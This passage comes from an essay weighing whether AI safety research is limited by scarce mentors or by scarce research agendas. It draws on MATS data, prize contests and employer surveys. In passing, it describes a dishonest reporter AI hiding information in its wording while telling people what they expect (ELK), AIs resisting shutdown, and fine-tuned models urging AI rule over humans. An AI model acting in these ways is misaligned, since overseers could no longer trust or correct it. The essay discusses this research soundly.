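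If mentors are scarce, even a very determined junior could spend a year failing to find one. Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's careers, and that the strongest applicants would presumably take a job straight away if they could get one. His reply makes it more likely that MATS helps people, but it doesn't show how much of that help comes from mentors.

Applications are only weakly linked to mentors' ratings, which gives some idea of how well MATS can predict who will succeed. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application information explained 7.7% of the variation in ratings (*R*²) for winter 2024–25, 33.9% for summer 2025 and 26.4% for winter 2026. Its summary puts the share below 25% in every cohort, but the last two values are higher.

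Some of this predictive power is probably luck. With *n* fellows and *p* predictors that are pure noise, the expected *R*² is *p*/(*n* − 1). MATS appears to have used five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the other two, with 57, 67 and 55 fellows. Noise alone would produce *R*² values of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 on average. The standard correction reduces the three results to roughly 0, 0.24 and 0.12. All three are below 25%, although MATS doesn't mention making the correction.

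The ratings cover only people MATS admitted, so they don't show that selection is close to random. Even a weak predictor makes a large difference when a programme admits very few people, so comparing alumni with other applicants may be unfair.

Suppose that application scores correlate at 0.3 with later research performance, explaining only 9% of the variation. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants. If both quantities are normally distributed and MATS chooses strictly by score, the people with offers will score, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the average applicant. Even without mentors, their later performance would average about 0.6 standard deviations above that of all applicants (2 × 0.3), better than roughly 73% of them. If the correlation is 0.5, the advantage is 1 standard deviation.

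Under the same assumptions, the gap between the people with offers and the 63 people on the waitlist is much smaller, about 0.16 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.27 at 0.5. Noisy selection therefore makes a comparison with people who narrowly missed a place fairly trustworthy, but it helps much less with comparisons to the average applicant or a typical independent researcher.

Selection may matter more for publications than for mentors' ratings. Using application information, MATS could tell fellows who later published from those who didn't about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. MATS warns that this is probably optimistic, because it tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was applicants' earlier publications. So when alumni publish more than independent researchers,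 one reason may be that they were already publishing more before they met their mentors.

Experienced researchers' first impressions are also unreliable. Thomas-Walters describes data that Lawrence Chan collected from a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 juniors, then rated them again later. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who turned out strongest had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This matters because a few people may produce most of a cohort's useful research. A commenter who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, disagreed that the best people are so hard to spot, saying that in their experience the lowest-rated people admitted to a course never turned out to be among its best participants.

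If rejected applicants do worse partly because rejection discouraged them, comparing them with fellows exaggerates the benefit of having a mentor. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme turned them down. Others kept going, including the essay's author, who was rejected twice for internships at OpenAI without an interview and later became a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who later led the centre's evaluations project, thinks she probably failed to meet the usual admission threshold for a machine-learning bootcamp.

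### Who answers the surveys

The 2024 survey's response rate of 46% implies that MATS had about 157 alumni from its first four programmes, of whom about 85 didn't reply. Of those who did, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. The share among all alumni was 36% if none of the other 85 were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much the result depends on the alumni who didn't reply.

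In Arb's own survey, four of the 24 people who replied (17%) said AI Safety Camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Assuming the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, Arb calculated a share of 1.6%.

The MATS publication tracker gives a rough check on whether survey respondents published more than other fellows. A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies, which MATS warned came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Among respondents whose last MATS phase belonged to the summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programme, about 39 of 53 (74%) said they had published since MATS. The tracker lists publications for 113 of 148 people (76%) from the same programmes. The respondents don't seem to have published much more than everyone else, though the tracker is more recent and so had longer to pick up new papers.

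There is no similar check for employment, where the bias may well be worse because people who have left AI safety have little reason to answer a survey about AI safety careers. MATS's employment figures from 2025 are also hard to use because its table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, while the commentary gives a range of 50–80% or more.

### Money, peers and reputation

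A MATS fellow also gets money, colleagues and a well-known name on their CV. Money may be the easiest of these to account for, because independent researchers can get similar amounts. The summer 2023 stipend was $4,800 a month, equivalent to $57,600 a year. Arb found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for people building their skills averaged $53,000 a year. MATS also provides housing and an office, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in income looks too small to explain a large difference in results.

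The effect of peers is harder to separate from the effect of mentors. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. In winter 2023–24, fewer than half of fellows (38%) told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable element. One alumnus valued learning how experienced alignment researchers think and credited mentors with most of that, but added that other contact with experienced people "fills the same niche". If that's right, an independent researcher in a good shared office might get part of what a mentor provides.

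Asked how MATS had helped them, alumni in the 2025 survey most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS wrote that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if several of these categories are added together. Mentors teach skills, introduce fellows to colleagues and write the references, so subtracting everything except skills would also remove part of the mentor's effect.

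Reputation affects jobs more directly than it affects research. Employers can infer from a place at a selective programme that somebody competent has already checked the applicant, so the place would help a fellow find work even if they learned nothing there. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that this is valuable because it saves employers time, but that value is separate from the value of supervision. Assessors could avoid the problem by judging the research without knowing which programme the researcher attended.

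Even a real benefit to the fellow may not increase absorption. Thomas-Walters notes that a fellow's new job adds to the field only if the fellow wouldn't have got it otherwise and the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good.

### German mathematicians after 1933

Economists have studied the effect of senior researchers more rigorously in mathematics. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses data on everyone who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. After taking power in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody.

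Waldinger compared students in departments that lost professors to the Nazi dismissals with students in departments that had no dismissals. Comparing strong departments with weak ones would have mixed the effect of good professors with the effect of good students, because the best students had tended to move to Göttingen and Berlin. The dismissals lowered the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country and could hardly go on supervising, and the universities couldn't fill most of the vacancies immediately.

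He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also raised the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. According to Times Higher Education, the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors were highly cited.

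These are large effects on a very able group of students, which counts against the idea that talented people do equally well wherever they train. They make it less likely that selection alone explains the success of MATS alumni. They also suggest that the quality of senior researchers matters a lot, in which case MATS may be right to turn away many of the people who offer to mentor.

The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI safety. A doctoral student works in a department for years, whereas a MATS fellow has a mentor for about three months before any extension. Waldinger also measured how good a department's professors were, and having weaker professors is different from having no mentor. Mathematics in the 1920s was a mature subject, and mathematicians largely agreed on what counted as a good result, while AI safety researchers agree much less.

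The dismissed professors also took their research problems with them. A new student in 1933 might have lost both a supervisor and a source of good questions, while a student close to finishing already had a thesis topic and mainly lost the supervisor. Students close to finishing therefore provide better evidence of the effect of supervision alone.

### The mentor also supplies the question

The same difficulty affects every comparison between MATS alumni and independent researchers. Even if someone matched the two groups perfectly on ability, money, peers and reputation, the alumni's remaining advantage, if any, could come from the supervisor or from the research question they worked on.

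The table gives the chance that a junior does useful research within a year in two imaginary fields.

| What the junior gets | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a mentor nor a good question | 10% | 10% |
| A good question but no mentor | 15% | 45% |
| A mentor but no question | 45% | 15% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

A study that compared fellows with juniors who had neither supervision nor a written list of questions would find a gain of 40 percentage points in both fields. In Field A, nearly all of the gain comes from supervision, and a list of questions would help very little. In Field B, a list would help almost as much as a fellowship.

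Existing programmes cover most of the rows. ARENA's participants mostly get neither a research mentor nor a question of their own. Researchers funded by the Long-Term Future Fund have usually proposed a project but often have no supervisor, although nobody has vetted their questions as closely as a mentor would. Some MATS mentors let fellows choose their own project, and the others provide one. But ARENA counts job applications, Sempere graded projects against expectations, and MATS counts publications, so we can't use their figures to fill in the rows.

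Even with consistent figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of having a mentor from the effect of having an idea to work on. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. If the thesis succeeds, it will count as a success for mentoring, even if the student needed the idea more than the mentor's help.

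## What happened when new agendas appeared without new mentors

Researchers sometimes publish a problem and invite anyone to work on it, which is the closest the field comes to adding an agenda without a mentor. If agendas are scarce, we should expect people without supervisors to respond and do useful work. If mentors are scarce, we should expect few of them to start, and most of those to stall or go wrong.

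None of these cases is a clean experiment, because most organisers gave at least a little help, some offered large prizes, and many of the people who responded already had colleagues or supervisors elsewhere.

### A prize for a hard conceptual problem

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a late 2021 report, describes the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows, which is the problem Alice gives up on in Wentworth's essay. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks fine. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the diamond. They worry that training will instead produce a reporter that works out and reports what a person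 watching the video would believe. Its answers would match an honest reporter's on the examples people can check.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center study eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. In January 2022 they opened the game to everyone. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples described so far. A method the centre hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break. The rules made the task unusually clear for an unsolved problem by listing nine features of the hardest situations, which entrants could use to test their ideas before submitting them.

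Entrants also got some supervision. The centre said it would try to answer every question in the comments, even "dumb" ones, and give short verdicts on rough outlines, for example that a proposal might qualify if it dealt with a particular issue. This was far less than a mentor gives, but it came from the people who knew the problem best.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The centre awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is a little more than the cost of stipends and computing for four technical fellows at MATS's 2027 rates. Some proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the centre, but most explored approaches the centre's researchers had already considered. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

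The entrants also duplicated one another's work. The results list 29 winning entries by type, and 16 of them share the basic idea of rewarding the reporter when a second AI can do something useful with its answers. The weakness of this idea is that a dishonest reporter can encode information for the second AI in its choice of words while still telling people what they expect to hear. The centre had said it might post popular ideas with a counterexample so that later entrants could move on, but many people still came up with the same idea independently. A mentor supervising all of them would probably have noticed the overlap sooner.

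Sam Marks's proposal shows why entrants found it hard to judge their own ideas. Suppose a thief raises the fake picture faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are almost identical, so an honest reporter would describe them in almost the same way. A reporter that imitates a human viewer would suddenly change its answer, because the viewer can no longer see the picture going up. Marks suggested penalising reporters whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed. The centre's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, so that adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too. No experiment on the models of 2022 would have settled this, since the objection concerns how a future AI might represent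 the world.

Marks won $20,000, the largest prize announced in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covered the first 30 proposals. Other entrants were still confused when the contest ended. One posted a link to his submission and asked where he had gone wrong. The winner of an honourable mention said he hadn't fully analysed whether his idea survived the known counterexamples. The centre admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes, even though it only had to grade the proposals.

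Many of the winners were already in the field, including Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who worked on safety at DeepMind, and Abram Demski of MIRI. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on the centre's board. These people had colleagues to discuss ideas with, and the contest gave them a reason to spend time on somebody else's problem. One less experienced entrant reported spending a lot of time on apparent dead ends, but also learning some basics of modern machine learning.

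Entrants sometimes helped one another. David Dalrymple, who won an early prize, estimated that reading a comment by Scott Viteri had doubled his chance of having his idea. He suggested that the centre give Viteri a quarter of the money, and Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. So public discussion can provide some of the help a mentor would, at least for people who already know enough to follow it.

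### Two contests for newcomers

AI Alignment Awards launched two contests in late 2022 with newcomers as the "main target audience". One was about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about the *shutdown problem*, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people switch it off. Entries were limited to 500 words. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

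These agendas were less legible than the ELK contest's problem. The organisers called their prompts "very open-ended" and were willing to pay people just for defining the problems more clearly. They would have preferred precise grading criteria, but thought researchers hadn't yet defined the problems well enough to write any.

So the contests depended heavily on the judges. Senior researchers, including Soares and Wentworth, were to choose the winners. If there were many entries, students and other junior researchers would screen them first. One machine-learning researcher complained that the four senior judges seemed to have only one first-author paper at a top conference between them. The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought seriously about the problems. Both could be right, in which case very few people could judge this kind of work in a way that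 outsiders would trust.

Experts disagreed about whether the shutdown problem was even open. A researcher with several papers on it commented that its technical side was mostly solved, and listed mathematical work he thought the community had ignored. A newcomer reading the announcement could not have known whom to believe, which is the sort of question juniors ask a mentor.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes worth a total of $61,000, the largest of which was $16,000. The organisers also count five honourable mentions but name six. The judges thought some winners understood the problems well but had made little progress on them. Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis understood one issue unusually well but that the proposal wasn't particularly promising. He found another winner's main idea new and interesting but said the paper offered little technical development.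 Not all the winners were isolated beginners, since one prize went to a team from Anthropic for using language models to write tests of other language models.

Two of the best entries were mathematical. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof about AIs that are meant to be indifferent to shutdown while pursuing some measure of success, called utility. He started from two conditions that both seem reasonable:

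1. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with higher expected utility.
2. If one action gives more expected utility than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the AI prefers that action. An AI that broke this rule would be giving up utility to change its chance of shutdown.

Snyder proved that an AI that always meets both conditions will sometimes have circular preferences. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the structure of his proof.

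| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The first condition makes the AI prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 11 is more than 10 and 1 is more than 0, and D to A for the same kind of reason. The AI therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Any method for making an AI indifferent to shutdown has to drop one of the conditions or allow circular preferences.

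A patient newcomer can check the result alone with arithmetic, but deciding whether it matters still takes someone who knows the field. Soares expected it to be useful for analysing proposals, since whoever makes a proposal has to break one of the conditions and justify doing so.

Ruthenis had won an ELK prize the year before, so the two contests drew partly on the same people. Elliott Thornley, who won the $16,000 for two theorems and a proposed solution to the shutdown problem, said he would keep working on the problem and has published on it since. Jan Betley received an honourable mention, and *Emergent Misalignment*, a widely discussed safety paper from 2025, has a lead author of the same name. If they are the same person, the organisers recognised a good researcher early, though the contest may not have changed what he did. The organisers' announcement of the winners doesn't cover what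 the other hundred or so entrants did next.

### A long list of experiments

Around the end of 2022, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offered newcomers a very different kind of agenda. Mechanistic interpretability is mostly experimental, and many of the models on his list are tiny. Each problem has a difficulty rating from A (easiest) to D. One of the easier problems is to find out what happens to a small network when a researcher swaps one simple mathematical function inside it for another. Another is to find out how a model learns to pick the larger of two numbers. A junior who can program could start on either the same day.

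A volunteer then made a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* to help people sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A public tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, splits the list into 339 rows, with space for finished work, the names of people working on each problem, and requests for collaborators or mentors.

Only 12 of the 339 rows show anyone's name or work. They list eight people, one of whom took five problems. Their work includes at least one finished post, one set of code, and one hackathon project that its author called "rushed and crude" and hoped to continue. The dated entries run from April 2023 to April 2024.

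These numbers are a minimum because a count of names misses any entry that consists only of a link. People also had to leave a comment and wait for approval before their entries appeared, so someone who worked on a problem for a weekend may not have bothered.

The empty rows are also less informative than they look, because their number depends on how many problems Nanda listed. If he had listed 30 and eight people had taken 12 of them, the response would look healthy, although the same people would have done the same work. Absorption depends on how many people did something useful, and eight in a year is still low, even if the real number is somewhat higher. By comparison, MATS had 18 interpretability fellows in one winter cohort.

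If mentors were scarce, we would expect a good list to get few takers and even fewer finished projects, as happened here. But the list may have had most of its effect by attracting people to the subject. Chan credited lists like it with much of the subject's popularity, and Nanda promoted his in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he described as partly "an ad" for it. Someone who did two easy problems, put them in a MATS application and got a place would be counted as a success for mentoring, even though the list would also have helped them enter the field, without replacing the mentor.

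The subject didn't run out of questions either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by Nanda that has the same title as the tracker, sets out problems the field might prioritise next. At least in interpretability, it is hard to argue that newcomers lacked a written list of things to try.

### Follow-ups to a surprising experiment

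In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a language model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, such as by giving dangerous advice or saying that AIs should rule over people. They released their data and code, so other researchers could repeat the experiment and change one thing at a time. The surprising result and working code made this about as clear as a research agenda can be.

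Other researchers quickly followed up, and four of the best-known papers came out in June 2025. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues wrote two of them, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. James Chua and colleagues wrote *Thought Crime*, on models that reason before answering, and a team at OpenAI wrote *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

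All four papers involved established researchers. Nanda co-wrote the two papers by Turner and Soligo, and Owain Evans, the senior author of the original paper, co-wrote *Thought Crime*. The fourth came from a company with its own safety researchers. The agenda spread within months, but these papers don't show that it spread to people without mentors.

Four papers from three groups make a very small sample, and choosing well-known papers favours well-known authors. The sample would miss a student who repeated the experiment alone and posted the result on a forum. Authorship also doesn't show how much supervision the senior researchers gave. It would be fairer to count every paper that used the released data in the first six months, including the ones hardly anyone read, and look up each author's previous work.

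Computing costs probably didn't keep such students out. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which is cheap to train.

### Whether newcomers can check their own work

The number of responses doesn't fit the idea that written agendas replace mentors only when the problems are empirical. One might expect that limit because a junior researcher can learn things from an experiment that they would otherwise have to learn from an expert.

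| Agenda | Kind of problem | What came with it | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | Conceptual | Answers to questions, verdicts on outlines, prizes | 197 proposals |
| AI Alignment Awards | Mostly conceptual | Online resources, prizes | 118 entries |
| Nanda's list | Empirical | Background reading and links | At least 8 people on 12 problems |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | Empirical | Data and code | Four sampled papers, all with established researchers |

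The conceptual contests drew far more people than the list of experiments, but only the contests offered prize money, and writing a short proposal takes less time than finishing an experiment. The quality of the responses is more informative, and it differed as expected. Someone who swaps a function in a small network and predicts the wrong result finds out the same afternoon, whereas an ELK entrant with a flawed idea usually needed a breaker to find the flaw.

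Coming up with an idea was the quick part of working on ELK. One co-author of the original report, who didn't work at the centre, spent about 100 hours on the report, partly to make sure it answered her own basic questions. In that time she produced the seed of one proposal, which took her less than half an hour.

Experiments can also mislead people who have nobody to ask. Nanda's list includes a problem on "interpretability illusions", in which part of a model seems to respond to one thing in one collection of texts and to something else in another. A beginner who looked at only one collection would report a neat but wrong finding. A whole group of problems on the list involves finding cases where standard techniques break. An experienced mentor already knows many of these cases and would tell the beginner to run a second test.

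Snyder's proof, however, is purely conceptual, and he could still check it without an expert. A better dividing line is therefore whether newcomers can check their own work, as they often can with both small experiments and short proofs. ELK was in between, because entrants could check their ideas only against the counterexamples already known.

A problem can also move across this line. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote a list of research areas in 2022 that included "honest AI", which covers finding out what a model holds to be true. He noted that researchers were already looking for clusters of true and false statements inside models. This work addresses a worry close to the one behind ELK, but in a form that a junior researcher could test on a computer. Somebody first had to translate the problem into that form, and MATS calls such people connectors. A field with hundreds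 of important but untranslated problems would have plenty of agendas on paper, but newcomers could use very few of them alone.

Written agendas probably do replace part of a mentor's work when newcomers can check their own results. Even then, there is little evidence that they replace all of it, since few people worked through Nanda's list in public and the prominent work on emergent misalignment had senior authors. The ELK results fit the view that uncheckable problems need experts, but they are not strong evidence that mentors would have improved the proposals. The centre's own researchers had spent about nine months on the problem without solving it, so well-supervised juniors might have failed too.

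### Prize money and outside support

People had begun proposing solutions to ELK before the centre offered any money, and it gave four of them retroactive prizes. After the announcement it received 197 proposals. The early proposers had less time, and others may have submitted early proposals without winning anything, but some of the increase surely came from the money and the deadline. A large response to a cash prize shows that people were willing to switch problems for a few weeks, not that they had nothing worthwhile to do before.

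Prizes haven't always kept people interested either. An earlier AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to its LessWrong page. The page lists a lack of prestige and the time needed to organise the contest as problems. A commenter on *Announcement*, the post that named the fourth round's winners, thought about 30 people had tried early on and become discouraged because the winning work looked so polished. The commenter had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. Another commenter thought AI safety camps, which give participants some mentoring, had been significantly more effective.

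If the first commenter is right, the contest lost people whom a mentor might have kept. A mentor can tell a junior that a weak first attempt is normal and suggest how to improve it, whereas entrants in most contests learn only whether they won.

Outside support is harder to rule out. One observer of the earlier prize thought every winner had either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to focus on it. A participant replied that they had developed their entry in their spare time, alongside coursework and research on molecules. Even that person presumably had academic supervisors, and supervisors who know nothing about AI safety can still teach someone to build and check an argument. A doctoral student who wins a prize without an AI safety mentor has still had research mentoring, unlike a self-taught engineer.

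Funders' calls for proposals resemble that experiment on a larger scale, but a strong response alone would be hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project each published research areas and offered grants. Applicants have to be able to plan and run a funded project, so many of those who can respond are established researchers or work for one. If many good applications arrived, that would show that such people wanted money or a new direction. To learn about juniors, we would also need to know how many applicants were new to the field, which areas they chose and who would supervise them.

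Even a small contest costs more than its prizes. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant to AI Alignment Awards for the shutdown contest, whose final prizes came to $39,000. The rest presumably paid for honourable mentions, publicity and running the contest. The centre's $274,000 for ELK doesn't include the weeks its researchers spent reading proposals, which they could otherwise have spent on research or supervising someone.

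### Agendas that nobody took up

All of these agendas became well known, which makes written agendas look more effective than they are. Suppose researchers publish 50 agendas without offering supervision, and only three attract anyone to work on them. People will remember the three and may conclude that a good write-up is enough. The other 47 leave few traces, so nobody can tell whether they were unclear or unimportant, or just needed a mentor.

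The list that Hendrycks co-wrote is a rare exception because it records how many people were working on each area. Only a handful worked on "power-averseness", which means training AIs not to gain more power than they need. According to the list, that area had plenty of easy technical problems that almost nobody had tried. Nobody was working on using AI to do research in moral philosophy. The academic paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had suggested projects in many of the list's areas the year before, so at least some of the neglected topics had been in print for months.

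A lack of mentors could explain this, but so could a lack of suitable people. According to the list, good work on moral decision-making would benefit from a course or two in ethics, which few machine-learning researchers have taken. Research on moral philosophy also has the lowest of the list's three ratings for tractability. Newcomers may have read the description and reasonably chosen another topic.

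In 2022, Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month programme at the AI safety company Conjecture that aimed to produce new agendas by helping a handful of people develop unusual conceptual approaches. Shimi concluded afterwards that it had largely missed that aim. The participants had time, funding and an experienced organiser, but still found it hard to come up with a new direction. One small cohort can't show that incubators don't work, and Kidd still cites Refine as the kind of incubator the field should have more of if ideas are the bottleneck. But even if agendas are scarce, paying people to write them may not quickly produce many good ones.

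## Weighing what employers and researchers say is scarce

Several organisations have asked people who run research teams what is scarce, and the answers mostly point to a shortage of mentors. Team leaders know which hires they failed to make last year and what their staff would do with more help. But they mainly describe what their own teams lack, and the field as a whole could lack something different.

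### What MATS heard in late 2025

MATS's account of mentor scarcity is based on 23 interviews from the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many of the 23 blamed a lack of senior supervisors.

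Technical organisations mostly wanted iterators. An employer who asks for more iterators presumably has work for them, so a lack of projects isn't limiting its hiring. However, MATS adds that producing people who set agendas "may hold higher expected value" for the field. MATS gives little argument for this and doesn't attribute it to the interviewees, so it may be MATS's own opinion.

These two claims are compatible. An organisation with a long list of experiments and one overworked senior researcher needs another supervisor, even if the field also needs research that no organisation is doing. The study is therefore evidence that existing organisations are short of mentors today, but it doesn't settle whether the field as a whole is short of agendas.

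Two other claims by MATS are harder to reconcile. It says the lack of supervisors pushes organisations to hire senior people who can set agendas and work alone, but also that organisations mainly want people to carry out established agendas. Perhaps they want experienced iterators who can design their own follow-up experiments. In a reply to a comment, MATS said AI companies now want a mix of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste". MATS uses *research taste* to mean the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers would want people with this ability whether agendas or mentors were scarce.

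### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS had done a similar study in early 2024, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 anonymous interviews. It began as a check on the common claim that research leadership is the field's main bottleneck, which MATS found "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even there people skills often mattered more than strategic insight. Most small organisations had formed around a founder's vision and had plenty of ideas.

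Safety teams at the big AI companies had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Those questions weren't yet legible projects, so part of the backlog reflected a shortage of legible projects. MATS thought experienced iterators could turn the questions into experiments.

The most informative answer came from growing organisations that wanted an amplifier with research vision. Several had noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they expected to have to choose between supervision and ideas. They decided to look mainly for people skills, because their existing leaders could provide the vision. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team likewise said that managers were the team's most important hire and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth.

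A contributor to the study wrote in the comments that many interviewees had asked for about fifty more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and only one or two connectors. The contributor thought each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. In the model, *p* would then be over 100, and the number of supervised places would be the limit.

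The same wish list shows why employers rarely ask for connectors. It includes one manager for every five iterators but only one connector for every 25 to 50, so an organisation whose founder already has an agenda may not need another connector. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since the company would say it had enough even if the economy badly needed new companies. The contributor replied that MATS had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

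Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions rather than many speculative new ones. This is evidence against a shortage of agendas if the funders are good judges of directions, but if Wentworth is right that funding keeps people on tractable but unimportant problems, the funders' preference helps cause the shortage. One interviewee said that another "big ideas" person would need really good ideas, because many such people don't have them. Those who think agendas are scarce could agree, since they claim that good agendas are rare, not that few people propose agendas.

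### Other surveys

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggle most to find people who care about AI risk and can "own and lead work independently". BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety, and its article ends by recommending one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites this research as confirming MATS's conclusion, but BlueDot doesn't say that supervisors are scarce. Employers would want independent people whether research agendas or mentors were scarce. BlueDot describes an ideal research lead as someone who, among other things, asks questions that open up new directions, and doesn't mention supervising juniors.

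A survey by 80,000 Hours gave a different answer. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the people that 38 leaders of AI safety organisations found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The list includes neither research supervisors nor people who set agendas. This shows how much the answer depends on whom an interviewer asks and how they put the question. It doesn't refute MATS's answer, because a role can be hard to fill without limiting how many juniors an organisation takes.

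In spring 2026, Constellation and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, reported that the field seemed to be getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10% of research talent. The two organisations had talked to about 30 senior leaders in six months. They gave no measure of returns and didn't define the top 10%.

Extra researchers would add little under almost any diagnosis. In the model, another capable junior adds nothing when mentors, agendas, money or jobs are the limit. Evidence of low returns therefore counts mainly against the idea that the field has too few capable people. Kairos and Constellation also say research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas other vacancies often attract five or fewer. They conclude that the binding constraint is a lack of generalists, such as programme managers and founders, and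 announced a training programme for generalists in the same post.

They also write that the bottleneck "isn't funding or ideas, it's people". But the ideas they describe are mostly proposals ready for governments and companies to adopt, or projects for growing the field. A field could have many of these and still lack a promising approach to the hardest technical problems.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management "a substantial bottleneck" and says that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. If so, the field could expand some of its supervision without taking up agenda-setters' time. MATS's experience suggests the gain would be modest, since its research managers saved the median mentor only four hours over ten weeks.

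### How far to trust the answers

MATS raises money to provide mentoring, and its 2025 write-up ends with an appeal for donations, so it benefits from a finding that mentors are scarce. But it also reported that employers thought three-month fellowships were often too short, and in 2024 it rejected the strongest version of the leadership claim. Neither finding helps MATS, so it seems unlikely that it slanted the results on purpose.

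The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem. MATS chose organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and readers can't tell how many interviewees mentor for MATS, hire its alumni or fund it. More importantly, most organisations exist because someone had an agenda. Interviewing their leaders leaves out people who wanted to start a group but never found a direction they believed in, and researchers who left because no available project seemed worthwhile.

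Employers also notice a shortage of mentors more easily than a shortage of research agendas, because a team without enough supervisors has overworked staff and an unfilled vacancy. If nobody has thought of a better agenda, there is no vacancy, and the team continues with its existing agenda.

When employers say they need "senior researchers", they may mean people who can supervise, people who can choose what to work on, or both. If interviewers don't ask which, they will probably record a shortage of mentors in every case.

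These sources are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that, outside grantmaking, it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and Kidd also gave feedback on the draft. Its agreement with MATS therefore adds little evidence.

### Better interview questions

Asking employers about particular projects and hours would be more helpful for telling a shortage of research agendas from a shortage of mentors than asking them what the field lacks.

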